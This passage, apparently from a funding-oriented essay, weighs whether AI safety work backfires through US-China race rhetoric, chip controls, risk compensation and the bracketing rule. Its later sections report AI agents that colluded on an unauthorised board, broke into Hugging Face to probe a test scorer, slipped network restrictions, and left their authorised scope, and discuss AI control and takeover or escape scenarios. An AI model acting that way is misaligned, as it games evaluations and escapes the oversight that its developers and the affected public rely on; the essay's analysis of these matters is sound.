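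The Chinese documents mostly support the critics. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, is about spreading AI through industry and, as Transformer reports, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project would need. Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI, but with far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion before and through its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, but its data centres would be hard to hide.

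Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking China into a race that might end in a Chinese victory, a war or the loss of human control. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a set of Cambridge essays, that the arms race framing can become self-fulfilling.

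Enough time has passed to check that prediction. American politicians and executives have talked about the race for nine years, and as of spring 2026 China's published policy had not become a drive for superintelligence. Either Chinese leaders discount the talk or its effect is slow. Either way, one more campaign or paper can hardly have provoked them much. There is better evidence of harm in the United States, where companies use the Chinese threat to argue against regulation.

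The framing can also do damage in China without changing the government's plans. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is one remark, reported second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible because safety advocates in each country depend on being able to say that the other side is reasonable.

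### Who moved whom?

Advocates had almost no effect on the race if governments would have done the same things anyway and only borrowed their language. The best evidence that advocates did change policy is their ties to officials who worked on it. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, a few officials did the key work. They had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

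The article discloses a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy, under its new name, is also Transformer's main funder. The article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticised race rhetoric since 2017. Neither fact makes the chain of names less credible, since an outlet would gain little by exaggerating its own funder's part in a policy it criticises.

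But a chain of names doesn't show what would have happened without those people. The US government had already restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to chips in 2019 and 2020. The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. Defence contractors had their own reasons to talk about China, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Suppose the controls had a 70% chance of happening anyway and people worried about AI risk raised it to 85% (invented numbers). Those people would then be responsible for 15% of whatever good and harm the controls did.

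When the government changed in 2025, the talk of a race continued but the policy reversed. The Biden administration took beating China to mean restricting chips, whereas David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, said it meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he wanted Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. He also used the release of DeepSeek's R1 model to defend scrapping Biden's executive order on AI. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, described the political usefulness of invoking China bluntly: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Because the race argument can support both a policy and its reverse, it probably isn't what decides between them.

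So policy often used the advocates' words, but placing people in government is the part of their work most likely to have made a difference. That should reassure someone who writes a cautious report on AI risk but worry someone who funds fellowships, because a fellow may spend years helping to carry out policies the funder never considered. CSET shows how mixed the results of such funding can be. *Mainframes*, its study of the language people use about AI, warns that a perceived arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety and security, yet CSET also supplied some of the people behind the chip controls.

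### What chip controls did

The Biden administration said the controls were meant to keep China from using advanced chips in weapons and in the supercomputers that help design them. A month earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said a lead of a generation or two in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Some officials were also motivated partly by worry about AGI, though this was not part of the legal justification.

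The effect of export controls on Chinese developers is less clear than either side suggests. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had reported 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality. This result provides little evidence about the stricter rules, though many people concluded from it that the controls had failed. DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules and that Washington banned in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

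The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to get round this. They then published their methods, which any developer could copy. If the shortage prompted some of those savings, the controls produced capabilities spillover of their own. It is unclear how much of the saving came from the shortage, because V3 also uses a mixture of experts, which cuts computation whether or not a developer is short of chips.

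Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs had fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make no sense for them to bet everything on scale. This fits equally well with the view that the controls steered China away from an AGI race and the view that a shortage of capital did.

China's response is clearer. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In May 2024 it set up a new state fund for the chip industry worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Most tellingly, when Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that the government wasn't only trying to get the most computing power as soon as possible.

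Self-reliance was Chinese policy well before 2022, and the first national chip fund dates from 2014. The controls can only have hastened it. Whether that matters depends on when advanced AI arrives, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without controls China would add 100 units of computing power a year, growing by 25% annually. With controls it starts at 30 units, but protected domestic manufacturers grow by 50% annually:

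| Years after the controls begin | Added that year without controls | Added that year with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 195 | 101 |
| 6 | 381 | 342 |
| 7 | 477 | 513 |
| 10 | 931 | 1,730 |

The lines cross after about six and a half years, which would be the spring of 2029 for controls that began in October 2022. The controls will have lengthened the American lead if dangerous AI arrives before then, but if it arrives well after, they will have helped create a stronger, more independent competitor over which Washington has lost its leverage. If China's domestic industry grows by only 25% a year, China never catches up.

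This explains much of the disagreement between Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, and Nvidia, which called them misguided. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips, but someone without that interest could agree with it just because they expect AGI to take twenty years. A funder who supports work on export controls has in effect taken a position on timelines, and whether they should expect the work to help or harm can depend on that position.

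### Looser safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI safety organisations of a different kind of harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety groups use the supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to get round standards that engineers have applied to dangerous systems since the Cold War.

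The argument starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later devised some of the earliest methods of risk analysis. Starr thought technologists should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, while the public, through its representatives, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. He proposed this limit during the arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition with a rival power evidently doesn't require a country to give up such limits.

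No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think developers have filled the gap themselves, and have given terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" looser meanings than safety engineers do. (A safety case was originally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.) The armed forces may then adopt AI that would have failed the older tests. Khlaaf and Myers West expect this to hurt the United States, since an adversary could exploit unreliable systems in American defences.

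The history supports their claim that an arms race is a poor excuse. The charge against people worried about existential risk is less convincing, because AI development would exceed Starr's limit on those people's own estimates. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years puts each person's risk at about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. That belief supports much stricter thresholds. It supports looser ones only if one adds that a rival will build the system anyway and that the rival's version would be worse, as national-security framing does. Advocates who warn of extinction without adding this can be accused of vagueness, but they are not asking anyone to accept more risk.

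### Opposition at home

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which has raised over $100 million. The policies it opposes include some that it says would help China pull ahead.

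These campaigns responded at least partly to safety legislation, so the advocates share responsibility for them. But technology companies were already using the Chinese threat to argue against regulation before AI safety had much of a lobby. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Without SB 1047, the industry would probably have organised later, against some other rule.

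Counter-lobbying also costs its sponsors more than it may seem. Suppose a campaign's chance of success equals its share of all the money spent on the issue. Advocates with $10 million against the industry's $90 million then have a 10% chance. If they spend another $10 million and the industry matches it, their chance rises to 17%. To push it back to 10%, the industry would have to spend an extra $90 million, nine dollars for each of theirs. (Real politics is less tidy, and a fund of $100 million can unseat politicians who would have backed ten other safety bills.)

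Partisan division is the more serious risk, since money can't easily reverse it. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but he cancelled dozens of other Biden orders that day, so this is weak evidence of a backlash against AI safety in particular. A clearer case came in spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of fraternising with Chinese officials, and the head of a group funded by Meta said that legislators who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

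Karnofsky thinks AI is unusually prone to this. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die, but in AI some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever an advocate wants. He also distrusts the usual compromise of giving a government new powers and leaving it to decide later how to use them, because nobody knows who will hold office then.

The domestic routes matter most for the funder's campaign. She can ask for safety testing without mentioning China, but her opponents will bring it up, so her campaign has to prepare an answer. The easiest answer, that testing will help America win, strengthens the framing her opponents rely on.

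### A lead as a bargaining position

Defenders of the security framing say it wins votes that arguments about extinction do not, and the record supports them. Invoking China helped pass chip controls, military budgets and deregulation, but only some of these have anything to do with safety. An advocate who builds a coalition on fear of a rival can expect its members to leave when safety and speed conflict.

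Karnofsky made a better argument to 80,000 Hours in 2025, saying that a deal to stop racing doesn't necessarily become easier when the two sides are equal. Suppose one side could cheat on an agreement for six months before the other noticed. If the two start level, the cheater ends up six months ahead, so neither can safely sign. If the United States starts a year ahead, a cheating rival is still six months behind, so the United States can offer a pause without falling behind. Karnofsky also thought that the United States probably had a higher proportion of AI workers who care about safety, though he said this could change. He works for Anthropic, which has a stake in the American lead.

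On his argument, the leader might offer a deal, but the other side would still have to accept it. To a country a year behind, a pause at current levels means permanent second place. It has a reason to agree only if it fears the technology more than coming second, or if the leader gives it something in return. Wiblin worried that some people want a lead so they can crush the other side, which would make a pre-emptive war more likely. Karnofsky did not want that either, and suggested that the United States could announce a more modest aim of getting through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power. That aim, which is close to the opposite of declaring a race for global dominance, would make a lead much less frightening to the country without one.

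Critics of race rhetoric predicted that it would make cooperation with China harder, but events in the autumn of 2026 went against this prediction. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments would hold talks on AI by November. Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a 10 November speech in which US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. In the spring, during the row over Sanders, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

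Nine years of talk of a race and four years of chip controls did not make an agreement impossible, but it is unclear whether they helped. Under Karnofsky's theory, the American lead would deserve credit. However, both governments agreed to the talks two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in gave them a concrete reason to want a hotline, whoever was ahead.

The agreement is also narrow, because an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods do not limit how fast anyone builds. Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could talk to China about accidents and still cite the race as a reason not to regulate American companies.

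## Can making AI safer lead developers to take more risk?

If American politicians won't restrain AI companies for fear of losing to China, the companies decide for themselves how much risk to take. Safety research affects that decision, because a developer that trusts its safeguards can release a stronger model or give the same model more freedom. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its main example, cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

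The arithmetic is short:

*total risk = danger per deployment × amount of deployment*

Suppose safety work cuts the danger per deployment by 20%, and developers respond by deploying 30% more. Total risk is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was, a rise of 4%. The break-even response is 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If developers deploy only 10% more, risk still falls by 12%. Large improvements are much harder to cancel than small ones:

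| Cut in danger per deployment | Extra deployment that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Valuing the project by its direct effect assumes that the amount of deployment stays fixed, which gives the project credit for the full 20%. Adding terms for capabilities spillover and race effects doesn't correct this, because a developer can respond to lower risk by deploying more, even if the research makes no model more capable and the developer has no rivals.

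### A developer with no rivals

*Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*, given the amount of safety work others have done, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much the lab prefers life without the new AI to a catastrophe.

A small increase in *C* raises the benefit by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The lab stops where the two are equal, which gives *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *S* is below *k*. With *k* at 1, the results are:

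| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

In the third column, each increase in safety work after the first row makes a catastrophe more likely. The lab is responding rationally by building more capability, because safety work has reduced the risk of doing so. Aeroplanes are a real example of the first step, in which making a technology safer leads people to use it more. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

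The last column shows why flying became safer in the end. Pilots can gain only so much from flying recklessly, and once they are close to that limit, further safety work leads them to take little extra risk. The same goes for a lab that already deploys the most capable system it can build and sell. Whether risk compensation matters for AI therefore depends on how much developers are holding back.

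One reader of the essay objected that developers are hardly holding back, in which case safety work is simply good. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but expected more restraint as systems became more dangerous. An example came in late September 2026, when Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A safety researcher who fixed that problem would make the model safer and also remove the reason for shelving it, so it would be wrong to value her work by comparing the model before and after the fix as if OpenAI would release it either way.

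### Rivals who can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a decisive advantage. The states can wait and learn, unlike the teams in the 2013 race model. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the enmity between the states, which is always less than 1.

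The table shows the model's solutions for a race in which one state starts a level ahead, using the settings from Stafford and colleagues' charts. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time. Where more than one outcome is stable, the table shows the safest.

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
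|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When the danger of the powerful version is 25%, both moderate rivals are afraid to use it. Neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. When researchers bring the danger down to 16%, both states decide that the powerful version is worth the gamble, and total risk quadruples. Further progress helps, but even at 6% the two states are worse off than when the technology was most dangerous. The bitter rivals were using the powerful version all along, so the same research cuts their total risk from 27% to 17%.

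In this model, better safety knowledge raises the risk when it leads competitors who were holding back to deploy, and lowers it when they would have deployed anyway. Safety research works best between enemies because they would deploy with or without it, though enmity itself never reduces the risk.

Sharing safety research can also change who is ahead. A hostile state that is somewhat behind will gamble on a technology it barely understands, but becomes more careful if it catches up. A state that is far behind doesn't compete, and shared research may turn it into a reckless competitor. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back small safety advances in weapons technology until they add up to a large one, or make the weaker version of a technology safer so that states prefer it. They caution that this doesn't make safety research harmful in general.

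It is unclear how seriously to take an outright reversal. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model by a team that includes Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. In that model, competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But the announcement says in a footnote that an increase in risk is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires an improvement that helps at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The two models have authors in common but differ on how easily the worst case arises, and neither contains data on AI companies. A partial offset seems more likely than a reversal, though that is little reassurance to a funder who expects only a small direct effect.

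### A fall from higher up

There is a more radical argument that doesn't need developers to respond at all. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, ask us to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. Chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now. They think that AI safety measures may be chalk, on four premises:

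1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

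Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, with a conclusion that most people will want to escape, and they consider three ways out.

Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability, and that safety needs precision whereas harm doesn't. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a chance lapse would do more damage the later it came.

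Others propose limiting the harm when an AI fails. The paper accepts ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to spread. In its climbing analogy, it also allows that handholds on the cliff might be worth installing, because they slow a fall as well as helping the climb. But it predicts that large-scale mitigation will run into the same obstacles, and mitigation cannot bring back people who have already died.

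A third group says it is a mistake to look only at the first failure, because we might learn from a bad one, the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or the worst might happen whatever we do. The paper's example of the last possibility is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the terrorist but doubt that we can be so sure of an AI catastrophe. They add that saving people along the way might make the catastrophe come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more money.

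The first premise does most of the work, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a failure today would do 1 unit of damage, that this grows continuously at 20% a year, and that safety work changes the average rate of failures from one every two years to one every four. (These numbers are invented.) If *h* is the yearly rate of failures and *g* the growth in damage, the expected damage from the first failure is *h*/(*h* − *g*) when the danger lasts forever. If the danger ends after a while, because researchers solve the problem or governments stop the technology, there is a chance that no failure ever happens:

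| How long the danger lasts | Expected damage without the safety work | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 7 years | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 10 years | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| Forever | 1.67 | 5.00 |

The argument holds if humanity has to live with growing danger indefinitely, but it fails if the dangerous period is short, as most people who work on AI safety hope it will be. Readers on an online forum objected that the paper assumes its conclusion. That is a little harsh, but its assumption of certain failure is close to what safety researchers dispute. They also pointed out that pausing is a safety measure that doesn't help the climber up, so the third premise is false for pauses.

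The second premise also has a weakness. A small fall is better for the climber than a large one because it ends her climb. A small AI failure doesn't necessarily stop anyone from building a stronger system next year, and if it doesn't, preventing it is like saving the village. The argument works only if early failures make people stop or change course.

### The thermostat

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the September 2026 essay whose model of company spending came up earlier, argues that visible failures make companies, governments and the public more cautious, so they put more effort into safety. Visible failures then become rarer, and caution fades. The essay compares this cycle to a jerky thermostat. Effort settles at a level that looks adequate to people who can see only the warning signs, and that level may be far too low if AI systems are hiding their intentions.

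On this view, safety work that suppresses warning signs mostly replaces effort that the next scare would have prompted. How much it replaces depends on how strongly people react. Let *D* be the effort that would prevent all visible failures, and let warning signs equal *D* minus the actual effort. If companies and governments supply *a* units of effort for each unit of warning, and outside funders supply *x*, then

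*total effort = (aD + x) / (1 + a)*

With *D* at 100 and *a* at 4, total effort is 80. Ten units of outside work raise it only to 82, because companies and governments cut their own contribution from 80 to 72. Four fifths of the outside work is lost, but it would be "useless" only if *a* were enormous. If a campaign instead raised *a* to 9 by making people react more strongly, total effort would be 90. This fits the essay's advice to pay for policy advocacy, so that somebody has a plan ready when the next incident happens.

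The essay even suggests that suppressing warning signs could be slightly harmful. It divides the future into three periods: one when AI systems couldn't take over even without special controls, one when only the controls prevent it, and one when the controls no longer suffice. Ideally, companies would leave the controls off in the first period, so that failures stay visible and survivable, and switch them on for the second. But nobody will announce when the second period begins, and the author doesn't know how long the controls would take to install.

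### After the attack on Hugging Face

The essay's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a test of hacking ability. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report.

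OpenAI and Anthropic did change their practices. Both paused some of their training, as described earlier, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

Binding rules changed much less. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, according to Reuters, and a US senator opened an investigation into the breach. But the White House accord is voluntary, and the alert channel with China doesn't restrict anyone's research. AI companies also disclosed other incidents that summer, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the break-in.

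The essay's claim about stronger commercial incentives is plausible, but the essay includes no budgets from before and after July, so any increase in spending is an inference.

The second half of the cycle, in which caution fades, is harder to see in so short a time. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped work again. These events could mean that OpenAI's caution faded and then returned, or that OpenAI stayed just as cautious throughout and its new safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's hacking abilities, which suggests that it had not stopped worrying.

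### Waiting for a worse accident

The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and led to no binding limit on AI development. People who hope that a future failure will lead to such a limit are hoping for a worse failure. The essay's example of a useful failure is an AI that copies itself out of the company, breaks into data centres and is eventually contained, but nobody can promise that it would be contained.

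Suppose that such an incident has a 20% chance of leading to a law that removes 1 percentage point of catastrophic risk. It is then worth 0.2 points. If more than one such incident in 500 escapes containment and becomes the catastrophe, the incidents do more harm than good, even before counting their ordinary victims. (These figures are invented too, but nobody has better ones.)

The policy might also be bad. A frightened government may nationalise a lab to win the race, or ban the wrong thing. The essay concedes that governments can overreact or do too little. It suggests that the world might be better prepared for pandemics today if well-funded groups had been lobbying for preparedness before Covid-19. That example is not encouraging, because Covid killed millions of people and even so large a warning was apparently not enough. A published critique found serious ethical and practical problems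 with a proposal to exploit AI accidents as warning shots, and suggested building a movement around job losses instead.

People can be warned about the dangers of AI before anyone is harmed. The reader who doubted that labs hold back also argued that much technical safety work, including evaluations, helps people agree on how dangerous AI is. This matters because the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead. A safeguard that hides a model's misbehaviour makes that developer take more risk, but an evaluation that shows the misbehaviour in a sealed test can make them more careful.

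## Does the bracketing rule permit leaving these effects out?

A safeguard can make developers bolder and an evaluation can make them more careful, so a funder who has studied a project's side effects may still not know whether those effects do good or harm. Kollin and colleagues' bracketing rule lets people ignore some of the consequences they are clueless about. However, applying it to AI safety often means discarding the direct effect along with the race effect.

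### What the rule removes

The rule applies to locations of value, the places where good and bad things happen. A location can be a person, a short episode in someone's life, or a region of space and time such as Europe in 2040. The value of an outcome is the sum of the values at all its locations. The person choosing has imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability distributions. For her, one option is better for a group of locations only if it is at least as good on every distribution in the set and better on at least one. If the distributions disagree about which option is better, she is clueless about that group.

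Bracketing then has three steps:

1. Find every group of locations about which she is not clueless. Each such group is a bracket-set.
2. Keep the maximal bracket-sets, meaning those that do not lie inside a larger bracket-set.
3. Rank one option above another if it is at least as good on every maximal bracket-set and better on at least one. If the maximal bracket-sets conflict, or there are none, the options stay unranked.

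Kollin and colleagues apply this to a choice between a charity that buys bednets and one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. Suppose the chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 20% to 80% if she pays for nets. (The paper's range starts at 30%, but then the nets could never be better than the wish for future generations, and the rule would give no ranking.) The wish has a total expected value of 6, while the nets have one between −60 and 30, so she is clueless about which is better overall, and also about which is better for any smaller group that includes future generations. The two children form the only maximal bracket-set, and the nets are better for that set because they are worth 10 and the wish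 is worth 1.

The donor has set aside future generations, but if population growth also harmed one of the two children, she would have to count that harm. Likewise, a funder can't use the rule to leave out "the race effect" or "capabilities spillover", because those are causal routes, not locations. She can leave out only the people or periods about which such a route leaves her clueless, and she must then leave out every other effect on them too.

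### Two cases

Two hypothetical projects each have a direct effect of +2, a race effect somewhere between −5 and +4, and a guaranteed effect of +0.1 on some other people. In the first project, the race effect falls on the same people as the direct effect. In the second, it falls entirely on a later period.

| | Race effect on the same people | Race effect on a later period |
|---|---|---|
| People the project aims to protect | −3 to +6 | +2 |
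| Later period | 0 | −5 to +4 |
| Other people | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | −2.9 to +6.1 | −2.9 to +6.1 |
| Left after bracketing | +0.1 | +2.1 |

The totals are identical, and the rule ranks both projects above doing nothing. But when the race effect falls on the same people, the +2 goes out with it and the +0.1 decides. If the other people were taxpayers who lost 0.1 instead, the funder would have to reject the project. A village library that brought those other people +0.2 would also rank above it. When the race effect falls on a later period, the funder can set that period aside and keep the +2, which is what people who value projects by their direct effect would like to do every time. (The table treats each group as a single location. If it consisted of many people, all affected alike, the rule would let in up to a thirtieth of those in the first column, with the same verdict.)

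Most work against AI catastrophe fits the first column. An interpretability grant aims to lower the chance that AI kills or disempowers the people alive when dangerous systems arrive. A more intense race raises the chance of the same event, for the same people, at about the same time. If the danger is extinction, there may be no "other people". That would leave only earlier episodes in the same lives, such as researchers benefiting from their salaries before the AI arrives.

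Work on present harms fits the second column better. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping fraudsters protects people from fraud this year, while its effect on the race matters mostly in the years when AI becomes dangerous. But this depends on the choice of locations. If they are whole persons, the filter belongs in the first column, because most of the people it protects will still be alive in the 2030s.

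Timeline effects make the choice of location matter even more. Suppose a project brings dangerous AI forward by one week and changes the chance that it kills everyone from 10% to something between 7% and 13%. Leaving aside any benefits of having AI a week earlier, people are certainly worse off with the project in the week before AI would otherwise have arrived, since they face some chance of being dead instead of none. In every later week, the funder is clueless about the project's effect. She must therefore reject the project because of that one week if her locations are weeks, but she gets no verdict if they are persons.

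Kollin and colleagues suspect that regions of space and time work better than persons as locations for long-term questions, because almost anything people do changes who will be born. If persons are the locations, the happy people who will exist only if the funder pays for a project can form the core of one maximal bracket-set, while those who will exist only if she doesn't can form the core of another that conflicts with it. Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the paper, finds it awkward that regions give more guidance, since a region of space and time doesn't seem to matter morally.

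A funder with more than two projects has a further difficulty. In another of the paper's examples, two people are affected by three options, and the second person's gains depend on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

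A ranks above B, and B above C, because in both comparisons only the first person's gain is clear. But C ranks above A, because its total is higher by 6 or 8 whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues reply that all three options are then permissible. They also show how someone with this circular ranking can avoid a series of trades that would leave her with a worse version of what she started with, but she still has no best project.

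### Does any known project lower the risk?

Clifton has warned that anyone who uses bracketing would still have to think about knock-on effects, because they help determine which locations form a bracket-set. Anthony DiGiovanni, another co-author, made the same point to a reader who welcomed the rule as a defence of first-order consequences. As in the first column, an option can look better for some people on its first-order consequences but leave us clueless about whether it is better for them once we count its other effects.

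The paper concludes that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over shaping the far future. The reader objected that AI might soon kill the people whom bednets save, so AI risk can't be set aside along with the far future. DiGiovanni answered that even if the danger is near, someone would still have to show that a specific project lowers it in expectation and is more cost-effective than alternatives such as the best work on animal welfare. He doubts the claim about cost-effectiveness, and doubts even more that anyone can show that a known project lowers the risk.

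He had defended that doubt in a series of essays in 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP*, a call for critiques of the series, puts its conclusion briefly: precise estimates and informal best guesses about long-run consequences should both be severely indeterminate. The argument goes roughly like this:

- People reason about the future with coarse hypotheses. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers many possible worlds, some far better than others.
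- Many possibilities have not occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni puts these into a catch-all hypothesis, whose contents are by definition unknown.
- The known possibilities are not a fair sample of the unknown ones, because people come across ideas through their interests, their friends and chance conversations.
- There are therefore many defensible ways to assign probabilities and values, with no principled way to choose among them. One project is better than another only if it comes out ahead on all of them.

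His case study is AI control, which means measures that keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. He divides the future into four outcomes: rogue AI takes over for good, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. The value of control work is then

*value = sum over the four outcomes of (change in probability × value of the outcome)*

He gives each quantity a range, and calls the ranges wild guesses. Control work changes the chance of a rogue takeover by −2 to +1 percentage points. It could raise the chance by speeding up capabilities, making companies complacent, or drawing people away from better safety work. A future under rogue AI is worth between 0 and 1 on his scale, and a future under benevolent humans is worth between 0.2 and 2.

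In one combination, control work lowers the chance of a rogue takeover by 2 points and raises the chance of benevolent human rule by 1 point. A rogue future is worth 0.7 and a benevolent human one 2.0. The main terms are −0.02 × 0.7 and +0.01 × 2.0, which add up to 0.006, and a slightly higher chance of malevolent rule brings the total down to 0.0058. If benevolent humans would make only 0.2 of the future, the total is −0.0122. He tests three such changes:

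| What changes between the two sets of guesses | Favourable guesses | Unfavourable guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How good the future is under benevolent humans (2.0 or 0.2) | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Whether control work lowers or raises the chance of a rogue takeover by half a point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Whether all of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, or only a fifth of it | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

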